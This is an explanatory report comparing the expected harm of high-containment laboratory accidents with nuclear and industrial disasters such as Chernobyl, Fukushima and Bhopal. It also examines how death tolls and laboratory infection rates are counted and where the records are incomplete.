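# Comparing the expected harm of laboratory accidents with nuclear and industrial disasters

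## What is being compared

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes, nuclear power stations and chemical plants all keep something harmful behind barriers that sometimes fail. Most failures hurt nobody. A handful of nuclear and chemical accidents, such as Chernobyl, Fukushima and Bhopal, did enough harm to change how governments regulate whole industries. No undisputed laboratory accident has killed thousands of people, but Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, argued that a single infected worker could start a pandemic that kills more than 100 million. Comparing laboratories with nuclear and chemical plants therefore means comparing a small, poorly known chance of an enormous loss with a better-known chance of a limited one.

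The comparison covers only accidents. It excludes the theft of a pathogen or an attack with one, which specialists class under biosecurity. They call the prevention of accidental exposure and release biosafety.

### High-containment laboratories

Hospitals and research institutes work with live pathogens to diagnose infections, test vaccines and treatments, and monitor circulating diseases. Most of this work needs only modest protection. In the opinion article *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, Zoppè (2022) explains that researchers often use disabled versions of a dangerous microbe and move to a high-containment laboratory when they need the fully infectious organism.

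Many countries grade containment in four biosafety levels. The table summarises the US definitions in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below it.

| Level | Microbes it suits | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
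| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or touched | A ventilated safety cabinet for anything that may splash or form a mist |
| BSL-3 | Can travel through the air and may kill | All work in a cabinet; respirators where necessary |
| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne spread, life-threatening, no vaccine or treatment | Airtight rooms, filtered exhaust air, often full-body suits |

At BSL-3 and above, fans keep air flowing inward from the corridor, so a leak draws air into the room. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, describes two designs for BSL-4 laboratories. In one, all work takes place inside sealed cabinets, and in the other, staff wear suits with their own air supply, and they shower before leaving.

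Biosafety levels do not exactly rank danger to the public. The World Health Organization's standard guidance, *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), warns against matching pathogens to levels mechanically, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the person carrying it out. Ebola and Marburg viruses, typical BSL-4 agents, kill many of the people they infect but spread poorly from person to person. For this reason, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, judged them unlikely to cause a global emergency.

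The greater worry is a potential pandemic pathogen. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) define it by four properties: it spreads efficiently between people, or probably would; it causes serious disease; the population has no immunity to it; and it differs genetically from anything now circulating. Some of the disputed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, has produced such influenza strains. According to Lipsitch and Galvani, these studies have typically taken place at BSL-3, the second-highest biosafety level, or an enhanced form of it.

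Nobody knows exactly how many high-containment laboratories exist. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) found no international register and widely differing counts. One survey counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories and 110 BSL-4 laboratories, the latter in 34 countries. Another project listed 69 BSL-4 laboratories, including those under construction, and WHO reported 43. GAO counts only 19 countries, plus Taiwan, with a working BSL-4 laboratory. In contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency lists every power reactor, a little over 400 in total. An accident rate per facility is therefore harder to calculate for laboratories than for reactors.

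### From exposure to pandemic

A laboratory accident reaches the wider world in steps, and it can stop at any of them. The first is an exposure, such as when a needle goes through a glove or someone breathes in droplets from a spill. According to WHO, human factors such as poor training or missing protective equipment account for more of the recent infections than faulty machinery does. Most exposures infect no one. Merler and colleagues cite US records for 2004 to 2010 in which laboratories reported 639 releases. Eleven of the reports involved infections, none of them fatal, and none of the infected workers passed the disease on.

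A laboratory-acquired infection is one caught through work in a laboratory, whether or not anyone notices it. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, describe a Dutch case from 2022 in which routine sewage monitoring detected wild poliovirus, and the source turned out to be a laboratory worker with no symptoms.

If nobody notices a laboratory worker's infection, it becomes an escape as soon as the worker leaves the building, as Klotz and Sylvester point out. A pathogen can also get out through air, waste or animals. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a faulty effluent pipe at a British high-containment site and caused an epidemic among livestock. Authors define escapes differently. Garbuglia and colleagues use a broader term that also covers events that affect only staff, and treating a count of these events as a count of escapes into the community would overstate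 the danger to people outside.

Whether an escaped pathogen spreads depends largely on its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The chain of infection dies out if this number is below 1 and tends to grow if it is above 1, though even then it may die out by chance, since the first patient may infect nobody. Merler and colleagues simulated influenza spreading from one infected laboratory worker through the households, schools and workplaces of the Netherlands, and counted an outbreak whenever the disease lasted five months or reached 1,000 cases. With no countermeasures, the probability of an outbreak rose from about 25% at a reproduction number of 1.1 to more than 80% above 2. Quarantine, contact tracing and school closures reduced that probability to below 10% for reproduction numbers under 1.5, and the typical contained episode ended after three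 infections.

Detection was the weak point in containment. At reproduction numbers above 1.5, up to 5% of the simulated escapes went unnoticed when health workers recognised 60% of infected close contacts, and up to 15% when they recognised 40%. Those recognition rates are assumptions, so the simulation is better evidence of what containment depends on than of how often it would succeed.

The escapes of SARS, the coronavirus disease that reached 29 countries in 2002 and 2003, ended well by comparison. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* records 13 laboratory-linked cases after the epidemic: six people infected at work, and seven contacts of one patient with a laboratory-acquired infection. This is reassuring about SARS but only weakly reassuring about influenza. SARS symptoms can take up to ten days to appear, which gives contact tracers time, and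 people without symptoms hardly spread the disease. For influenza, Merler and colleagues estimate that up to half of infections come from people without symptoms.

An outbreak becomes a pandemic when travellers carry it abroad faster than health services can trace it. A laboratory's location therefore affects the risk. About three-quarters of working BSL-4 laboratories are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. In the Dutch simulation, a rural site made a global event three to five times less likely. Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, modelled the final stage, spread between 195 countries over 30 days. India, the United States and China had the most infections by the end, whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or from nature. But their model starts with 1,000 people already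 infected, so it doesn't estimate how often an accident would lead to that many infections.

Researchers disagree about whether a laboratory accident has ever caused a pandemic. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Because the list includes only accidents that were noticed and reported, it doesn't show what usually follows an exposure. It counts the 1977 influenza pandemic as a laboratory accident, but Williams and colleagues call that pandemic's origin contested, with an escape from a vaccine trial as the main rival explanation. The origin of COVID-19 is even more contested.

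Official planning may leave out the last step. The UK Cabinet Office's *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen*, an entry in the British register of national risks, gives as its "reasonable worst-case scenario" an influenza-type outbreak that stays local and ends within weeks. The entry says it is more likely that a worker reports the exposure, gets treatment and infects nobody. Both scenarios are sensible for a hospital to prepare for, but neither includes the wider spread that leads people to compare laboratories with reactors.

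### Harm with a ceiling and harm that spreads itself

In a nuclear reactor, splitting uranium leaves radioactive products in the fuel that keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel needs cooling long afterwards. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and part of it may melt, which engineers call core damage. If the containment building also leaks, the wind carries away radioactive gas and dust. In a toxic chemical release, a tank, pipe or valve fails and a poisonous gas or vapour spreads from the break.

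A nuclear or industrial site holds a fixed quantity of dangerous material, which thins out as it travels. Doubling the release roughly doubles the concentration at each point downwind, and far enough away the dose is too small to kill anyone outright. Radioactive material also decays. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 is gone in eight days, though caesium-137 takes thirty years. An analyst can therefore set an upper limit on the harm, which may be very high, by assuming that the entire stock escapes in the worst weather and counting the people in its path.

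A transmissible pathogen multiplies instead of thinning out. Suppose that each infected person infects two others and that each round of infection takes three days. One case becomes more than a million new infections in the twentieth round, two months later. Had the accident infected ten people at the start, the epidemic would have reached the same point about ten days sooner, and that is nearly all the difference it would have made. In the simplest mathematical model of an epidemic that nobody controls, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

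*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

where *R* is the reproduction number at the outset. This gives about 58% of the population for *R* = 1.5 and 80% for *R* = 2. The amount that escaped appears nowhere in the equation.

The size of a laboratory accident matters at the beginning because it affects whether the infection takes hold. If one infected worker has a 25% chance of starting an outbreak, ten workers infected independently have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A larger accident is also easier to notice, which tends to lower that chance. Once the disease is spreading widely, immunity, treatment and changes in people's behaviour limit the harm, but people by definition lack immunity to a potential pandemic pathogen.

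Some pathogens in high-containment laboratories do not spread widely from person to person. People who inhale anthrax spores may die but do not pass the disease on by breathing, so a cloud of spores acts much like a cloud of poison. Anthrax leaks therefore belong with chemical plant accidents in this comparison. When spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979, most of the patients lived or worked within 4 kilometres, according to Dhawan and colleagues. Lipsitch and Galvani also distinguish a wider group of agents, including the haemorrhagic fever viruses, whose accidental release can do only limited harm because of how they spread or whom they can infect.

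### Expected deaths

WHO supplies most of the vocabulary. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which endangers nobody until someone comes into contact with it. Likelihood is the probability of an exposure or release, and consequence is the severity of what follows. Risk combines the two. The usual way to combine them into a single figure is to multiply the deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

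expected deaths = (*p*₁ × *d*₁) + (*p*₂ × *d*₂) + …

For laboratory work, the probability of the worst outcome is the chance of an infection in a given year, times the chance that the infection escapes, times the chance that the escape grows into a pandemic.

Two activities can be equally dangerous when measured by expected deaths, even though few people would feel that they are the same. Suppose one activity kills exactly ten people every year. Another has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected deaths are 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000, which is also ten a year. Over a century, the first kills a thousand people, while the second has a 99.9% chance of killing none.

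The second activity is also much harder to measure. Suppose its true yearly probability were 1 in 10,000, so that its expected deaths were a hundred a year instead of ten. A century without an accident would still be 99% likely. A clean record is therefore little help in choosing between the two estimates, and an analyst needs other evidence. The difficulty is worst where losses are fat-tailed, meaning that very large events are common enough to dominate the total.

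Engineers state accident rates per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year, and biosafety researchers similarly use laboratory-years. This makes the two rates easy to put side by side. Judging whether a year of a certain kind of laboratory work is more or less dangerous than a year of running a reactor also requires knowing where the figures come from and deciding whether the average is the right thing to compare.

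## How the harm of an accident is counted

Calculating expected deaths requires a death toll for each possible outcome. Past accidents are the obvious source, but experts still disagree about the tolls of even the best-studied disasters. Official bodies and independent researchers have published figures for Chernobyl ranging from about 30 deaths to 40,000. Most of that gap comes from what each author chose to count, and very little from disagreement about what happened.

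### Five ways to count

The simplest measure is the number of immediate deaths, those caused within days or months by an explosion, a poison or a very large dose of radiation. Doctors can usually identify the victims and the cause.

Later deaths are harder to count. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other, so nobody can identify the individual victims. Analysts instead estimate the dose a population received and use a model to estimate how many extra deaths it will cause. The response to an accident can also cause deaths, for example when a hurried evacuation separates frail patients from their nurses and medicines.

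In a death count, a child and a ninety-year-old each count as one. Years of life lost instead adds up how much longer each victim would otherwise have lived. Suppose an accident kills 30 workers who each had 40 years left to live, and the evacuation kills 200 nursing-home residents who each had three. The evacuation was worse by deaths, 200 to 30, but the accident was worse by years of life lost, 1,200 to 600. The choice of measure also matters for epidemics, because some strains of influenza kill mainly old people and others kill many young adults.

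A monetary measure can include harms that involve no deaths, such as abandoned homes, slaughtered livestock and decades of cleanup. But cost estimates mix the damage with the cost of the response, and compensation depends on the courts and on how rich the victims were.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (UNSCEAR, 2011), a review by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, counts two workers who died almost at once and 28 who died of acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026), by one of the doctors who treated the victims, gives 32 immediate deaths. Another 19 patients who survived the syndrome had died by 2006, and whether they belong in the toll depends on the cause of each death.

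Thyroid cancer is the clearest later effect. Children drank milk containing iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. According to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* (2018), doctors registered about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in the affected areas. Radiation probably caused a quarter of them. Gale puts the excess higher, at about 7,000 cases, with fewer than ten deaths. A tally of deaths therefore leaves out nearly all of Chernobyl's best-established harm to the public's health. It also leaves out the upheaval for the roughly 340,000 people the authorities relocated.

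Everything beyond these figures is a projection. Most projections use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. Scientists measure dose in sieverts, a unit that allows for the fact that some kinds of radiation do more damage than others. Adding up everyone's dose gives the collective dose, in person-sieverts, and then

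projected deaths = collective dose × risk of fatal cancer per sievert

Under this model, the predicted number of deaths depends only on the collective dose, however many people share it. A thousand people who receive 100 millisieverts each have a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts, and so do 100,000 people who receive one millisievert each. At a risk of 10% per sievert, the model predicts ten deaths in either group. If doses below 5 millisieverts, for example, were harmless, the larger group would have no deaths from the radiation.

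*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, gives three projections, each for a different population. For each projection, the collective dose is the number of people multiplied by their average dose, and the risk per sievert is the number of projected deaths divided by the collective dose.

| Population | Average dose (millisieverts) | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Projected cancer deaths | Implied risk per sievert |
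|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 66 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| About 6 million people: the same groups and residents of other contaminated areas | 14 | 84,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 570 million people in Europe | 0.5 | 285,000 | 16,000 | 6% |

The best-known independent estimate is higher, at 40,000 deaths. Fairlie (2016), in *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll*, took a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts from UN figures and multiplied it by a risk of 10% per sievert. Friends of the Earth Austria, which campaigns against nuclear power, commissioned the study, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The estimate is consistent with the projection of 4,000, which uses the same risk per sievert but includes a tenth as much radiation because it covers only the 600,000 most exposed people.

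Scientific American (2006) described 4,000 as the most commonly reported toll, though that figure covers only about a thousandth of the people in IARC's European study. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and governments that publicised the projection, more cautiously wrote of "up to several thousand" fatal cancers among the most exposed groups and warned that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. Later writers have also mislabelled the number. Gale attributes it to UNSCEAR and describes it as 4,000 cancers, whereas IARC traces it to a 1996 projection of 4,000 deaths.

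IARC and Fairlie disagree about Europe as a whole, partly over the dose but more over the risk per sievert. Radiation scientists have often assumed that a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose received at once, which would justify a lower risk per sievert. Little (2026), in *Health effects on humans*, a review for the international commission that sets radiation standards, found hardly any sign of this in the Chernobyl studies. That favours the higher risk, but the studies are too imprecise to settle the matter. Among Ukrainian clean-up workers, a dose of one gray (for this kind of radiation, about one sievert) raised the risk of most types of leukaemia by an estimated 221%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 761%. The estimate for survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their dose in an instant, is 475%. The workers' interval is wide enough to include both that figure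 and almost no effect. IARC's 95% interval for deaths in Europe is similarly wide, from 6,700 to 38,000, and its upper end is just below Fairlie's total.

Critics doubt that the linear model holds at very small doses. Over twenty years, the average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl and roughly 20 from natural sources. IARC relies on a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that risk falls in proportion to dose, all the way to zero. Gale reports that most scientists accept the model, and that few data support the rival idea that small doses are good for people. UNSCEAR objects mainly to how people use the model. It regards projected death tolls as "extremely uncertain" when they come from multiplying trivial individual doses by very large populations.

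Counting cancers is unlikely to resolve the dispute. IARC estimates that 16,000 deaths would be about 0.01% of all cancer deaths in the population, which implies a total of some 160 million. A total of that size typically varies by about 12,600 (its square root) through chance alone, and changes in smoking, diet or diagnosis add further variation. All 16,000 deaths could therefore be real without being detectable in the statistics.

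A comparison with laboratories should include the projected deaths from reactor accidents, because nearly all the expected deaths from laboratory accidents also come from models. Counting only confirmed deaths for reactors but modelled deaths for laboratories would make laboratories look worse than they are. IARC's 16,000 is probably the best single figure for this purpose, because it covers most of the exposed population and has a stated uncertainty.

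### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and their fuel melted. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,500 people, and these deaths should not be counted in the toll of the nuclear accident. The reactors released about a fifteenth as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl and about an eighth as much caesium-137. Nobody developed acute radiation syndrome. In 2018 the Japanese government recognised one plant worker's fatal lung cancer as an occupational illness due to radiation.

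The UN committee concluded that researchers had documented no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and that future effects were unlikely to be discernible (UN Information Service, 2021). Hamaoka, in *The novel terminology ‘discernible’ undiscerned Conclusions*, objects that "discernible" refers only to statistical power. The committee's report acknowledges that an increase in cancer can exist but be too small to detect.

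The linear model can be used to estimate how large an undetected increase might be. Little puts the collective dose to Japan's population in the first decade at 32,000 person-sieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of 6% to 10% per sievert, that dose would cause roughly 1,900 to 3,200 deaths, among tens of millions of cancer deaths from other causes. Anyone who accepts the linear model should therefore expect some deaths, although UNSCEAR distrusts this kind of calculation.

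Doctors who screened children in Fukushima found many thyroid cancers. One research group blamed radiation, but other specialists sharply criticised its study. Japan's Ministry of the Environment cites the UN committee's view that the screening may have picked up tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

The Fukushima evacuation did more measurable harm than the radiation. Little cites studies in which deaths among elderly people evacuated from nursing care rose by 50% to 200%, probably because the move disrupted their care. Japan's official count of disaster-related deaths, which covers people who died later from the disruption and stress, is about 2,300 for Fukushima prefecture. Some of these deaths were due to the earthquake and tsunami, which also wrecked homes and hospitals there. Most of the dead were old, so their deaths would make up a smaller share of the harm if it were measured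 in years of life lost. The evacuation also helped keep residents' radiation doses low, so a fair estimate of its net harm would subtract the cancers it prevented. The same problem arises in epidemics, where closing schools or postponing operations protects some people and harms others.

Fukushima was one of the most expensive industrial accidents in history. In 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate for compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant to 23.4 trillion yen, then about $160 billion.

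### Bhopal and Banqiao

Accidents at chemical plants and dams have quickly killed far more people. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and the Indian government later used 5,295 when it sought more compensation. Amnesty International estimates that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 over the next twenty years.

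Measuring the Bhopal disaster by compensation would make it look like a minor accident. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million. Officials later counted more than 550,000 injured people, so the settlement would come to less than $900 per injured person even if the families of the dead had received nothing.

The deadliest failure of an industrial structure was probably the collapse of the Banqiao dam in Henan, China, in August 1975, when extreme rain from a typhoon caused it and dozens of other dams to fail. Officially, about 26,000 people drowned. Estimates that add deaths from famine and disease in the following weeks reach 171,000, and some go as high as 230,000. The toll therefore depends on whether these later deaths are counted. An analyst who includes famine deaths after a dam failure should, to be consistent, include evacuation deaths after a nuclear accident.

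### The accepted laboratory record

Laboratory accidents have a much smaller confirmed toll. The table draws on Williams and colleagues, who list accidents that specialists generally attribute to biosafety failures, and on Dhawan and colleagues.

| Accident | What happened | Human deaths |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany and Yugoslavia, 1967 | A shipment of monkeys carried Marburg virus to laboratory workers; 32 people fell ill | 7 |
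| Birmingham, 1978 | Smallpox infected Janet Parker, who worked at the medical school; how it reached her is uncertain | 1 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant; 96 cases by the Soviet count | At least 68 |
| Beijing, 2004 | A student at a virology institute caught SARS and infected her mother and a nurse; 9 cases by the first official count | 1 |
| Southern England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus infected 278 farm animals | 0 |
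| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine factory released brucella bacteria in its waste gas; 10,528 recorded cases | 0 |

These accidents killed about 77 people, nearly all at Sverdlovsk, where the plant produced anthrax for weapons. A weapons plant is a poor guide to the danger of medical research, and the toll from accidents in civilian laboratories alone is lower. If immediate deaths were the only measure, though, Sverdlovsk would count as a worse disaster than Chernobyl.

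Even the Sverdlovsk toll is uncertain. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, witnesses claimed about 105, and one article mentioned as many as a thousand. Dhawan and colleagues cite reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. The Soviet authorities also tried to conceal Chernobyl, but radiation sensors at a Swedish nuclear plant soon revealed the accident. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak thirteen years after it happened.

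A count of human deaths misses other harm from a laboratory accident. In Beijing, officials quarantined 747 people at the institute to stop an outbreak of nine cases. The British foot-and-mouth leak killed no people but led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals. Williams and colleagues put the cost of the leak at £47 million, and Dhawan and colleagues put it at £200 million. The higher figure is about $400 million at the exchange rate of the time, not far below the Bhopal settlement before adjusting for inflation.

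### The totals from seventy reported leaks

The accepted manuscript of the review by Dhawan and colleagues gives much larger totals for laboratory accidents, with 1,152,189 infections and 702,267 deaths across its 70 reported leaks. That would be more deaths than Chernobyl, Bhopal and Banqiao caused together, even on the highest estimates above.

The manuscript attributes 99.9% of the cases and deaths to five events but lists six: a contaminated polio vaccine in the United States in 1955, the 1977 influenza pandemic, Sverdlovsk, an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis in 1995, the British foot-and-mouth leak and Lanzhou. The influenza pandemic, whose origin is contested, accounts for more than 700,000 of the deaths. The remaining reports, which span more than a century, account for fewer than 2,300 deaths.

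Some of the remaining deaths may not belong in the count either. The 1995 epidemic, which mosquitoes spread through Venezuela and Colombia, killed about 300 people. Many investigators suspect a laboratory source, because the virus matched a strain that a local laboratory used in its diagnostic reagents. But the same strain caused outbreaks from 2000 to 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it, and some of the specialists then reconsidered. Ten more deaths followed from polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories had made and failed to inactivate properly, which was a product defect rather than an escape from containment.

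The totals for infections and deaths make little sense together, and neither is fit for comparison with industrial accidents. The 1995 epidemic had at least 100,000 cases and Lanzhou 10,528. Even if the Cutter vaccine infected all 220,000 people exposed to it, about 820,000 infections remain, and only the 1977 influenza pandemic was big enough to account for them. But 700,000 deaths among 820,000 infections would mean that the influenza killed 85% of the people who caught it, and Dhawan and colleagues describe the strain as having low virulence. Most likely, their total for deaths includes a worldwide estimate for the pandemic, while their total for infections includes a very incomplete count of its cases. In the version they published in January 2026, they omit both totals and note that estimates of deaths in 1977 vary widely.

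The reported death toll of laboratory accidents is between about 80 and 2,000, excluding the disputed influenza and encephalitis epidemics and the faulty vaccine. Even the upper figure is below the first official death count at Bhopal. Williams and colleagues similarly judge that failures of biosafety and biosecurity were a relatively minor threat to health in the twentieth century.

A list of undisputed laboratory accidents is bound to include few large ones. Williams and colleagues point out that the mildest accidents go unnoticed, while a major outbreak is difficult to trace and the people responsible have a strong reason to hide their part in it. The recorded accidents are therefore mostly of middling severity. An epidemic that began in a laboratory can also look like a natural one, whereas a destroyed reactor is hard to mistake for anything else. If an escape had killed millions, researchers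 might well still be arguing about its origin, as they are about the 1977 influenza and COVID-19, so the list would omit it. The case for worrying about laboratories therefore rests on pandemics that have not happened or whose origin is disputed.

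## Probability as frequency: what laboratory accident records show

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an accident is to count past accidents and divide by the amount of activity that produced them. If 50 laboratories operate for ten years each and their workers catch two infections, the rate is two in 500 laboratory-years, or 0.4% a year for each laboratory. Estimates of expected deaths usually start from this kind of rate, because most escapes into the community would begin with an infected worker.

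Laboratory accident rates are calculated by dividing the number of events by the amount of activity, and both numbers are unreliable. Many infections never enter the records, so the count is too low. The amount of activity is often a guess, because nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories exist or how many hours people spend in them.

### Four infection rates

Few records include both infections and a measure of activity, such as hours worked. The two most cited rates come from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). One is based on reports to the US select agent programme, which regulates work with especially dangerous microbes and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. The other is based on records from the in-house BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which include working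 hours. *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (CIDRAP News, 2013) describes a third rate, which government scientists calculated per worker from the select-agent reports. A Canadian rate can be calculated from figures in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024).

| Records | Infections | Activity | Rate | 95% range |
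|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents, BSL-3 only, 2004–2010 | 4 | 2,044 "laboratory-years" | 1 in 511 | 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 200 |
| US select agents, all laboratories, 2004–2010 | 11 | About 70,000 worker-years | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 12,700 to 1 in 3,600 |
| NIAID laboratories, 1982–2003 | 3 | 634,500 hours, or 317 full-time worker-years | 1 in 106 | 1 in 510 to 1 in 36 |
| Canada, 2016–2022 | 28, including suspected cases | 6,795 licence-years | 1 in 243 | 1 in 370 to 1 in 170 |

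The last column accounts only for chance variation. With just three or four infections on record, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than the calculated one, even if the laboratories reported every infection.

The two US rates per worker differ by a factor of 60, which is far too much to be due to chance. Part of the gap probably comes from how the workers were counted. NIAID's hours add up to about 14 people working full time for 22 years, while the select-agent rate counts everyone with permission to handle the agents, about 10,000 people a year, however rarely they did so. The NIAID records also start two decades earlier, and an institute that follows its own staff may miss fewer infections than a national programme that relies on reports from others.

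Any estimate depends heavily on which of these records it uses. A laboratory with five full-time workers would have about a 5% chance of an infection each year at the NIAID rate, but a 0.2% chance at the select-agent rate per laboratory.

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, analysed the select-agent reports and considered the infection rate low. The rate was 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers a year, compared with 16 to 22 cases of occupational illness per 10,000 in scientific research generally. This is a fair comparison of the dangers to staff, but it is less useful for judging the danger to the public, since most occupational illnesses are not contagious.

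### What counts as a laboratory

The 2,044 laboratory-years in the select-agent rate include time from registered entities working at BSL-2 and BSL-4, although the four infections occurred at BSL-3. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge this and explain that separate figures were not public. Leaving out the BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratory-years would raise the rate.

A second mismatch has the opposite effect. A registered entity is an institution, such as a university, and it may run several laboratories. The figure of 2,044 averages 292 a year over seven years, close to the 275 registered entities in *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, so it probably counts entities rather than laboratories. The 21 entities surveyed for that report had an average of seven laboratories each. The National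 Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* puts the number of laboratories registered through CDC in 2010 at 1,495. If that many had operated throughout the seven years, there would have been about 10,500 laboratory-years, and the rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.04%.

The much-quoted 0.2% is therefore closer to a rate per institution than a rate per laboratory. If we also consider the NIAID record, the yearly chance of an infection in a US BSL-3 laboratory could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 5%, not counting unreported infections.

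A worldwide rate is even harder to calculate because counts of laboratories differ widely. One count found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories, but Williams and colleagues cite a search of scientific publications that found at least 460. Dividing by one number instead of the other would change the rate nearly eightfold. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* cites the same search as finding BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries, while Tieman and colleagues cite it as finding 57 laboratory locations, most likely because they mistook the number of countries for the number of laboratories. In 2009 GAO found that no US federal agency was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories, even though the United States probably has more of them than any other country.

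### Infections that nobody reports

Reports of accidents can increase without any change in safety. Laboratories that worked with select agents or came across them sent the CDC 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010. CDC scientists attributed the increase mainly to outreach and clearer guidance. The US Army's infectious disease institute recorded incidents on 0.054% of entries to its BSL-4 laboratories in 2010 and 0.261% in 2011. The rate rose almost fivefold because the institute had begun to record pinholes and small tears in outer gloves. It reported no illnesses in either year.

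Infection counts are more reliable than incident counts because a sick worker is harder to overlook than a torn glove. But they still depend on someone linking the illness to the laboratory and reporting it. According to the inspector general, 201 of the 275 select-agent entities reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 to 2015, and CDC feared that some of them were hiding accidents or failing to notice them.

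The inspector general's survey of 21 entities found no evidence of underreporting. Seven had never reported anything, and they averaged three laboratories, compared with nine for the rest. Smaller institutions should have fewer accidents, so some of the seven probably had nothing to report. The survey was a weak test, though, because it relied on the entities' own answers and on whether inspectors had cited them for failing to report. Eight of the 21 named fear of the consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation, as an actual or potential obstacle to reporting.

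Other US records have larger gaps. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires reports only of accidents with genetically engineered material. The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of these reports, which describe hundreds of accidents, most of them without an infection. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), Klotz analysed 128 incidents reported to NIH and calculated a rate of escape five to ten times higher than the select-agent data imply. According to a supplement to the article on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website, past reporting to NIH was "sporadic" and many incidents are likely missing.

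Often the worker doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. In eight of the 11 relevant infections Klotz found in the NIH reports, neither the worker nor the institution knew how the infection had happened. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The route of exposure was unknown for 31% of infected people, compared with 10% of those who were exposed but stayed well. Of the infected group, 11% had received preventive drugs within a week, compared with 30% of the others. The drugs may have prevented some infections, but people who don't know they have been exposed have no reason to ask for them, and they are the most likely to carry a pathogen home.

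### Lists of accidents without a denominator

Several researchers have compiled lists of laboratory accidents from journals, newspapers and official documents. These lists show what can go wrong, but they do not give an accident rate per laboratory.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. That is about 1.7 events a year, a figure that Williams and colleagues quote with many reservations. The events vary widely and include the 2001 anthrax letters, alleged weapons tests on prisoners, infected cattle on an American research island, and missing laboratory mice. Manheim and Lewis describe their search as non-systematic and call the count a lower bound.

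The dates of the events also show how much such a list depends on disclosure. Of the 71 events, 28 fall between 2003 and 2006. More laboratories were working on dangerous pathogens in those years, in response to the anthrax letters. But a campaign group called the Sunshine Project also used freedom-of-information requests to obtain American universities' accident records from the same period. Manheim and Lewis think that many of the events would otherwise have stayed unknown. They report that an earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

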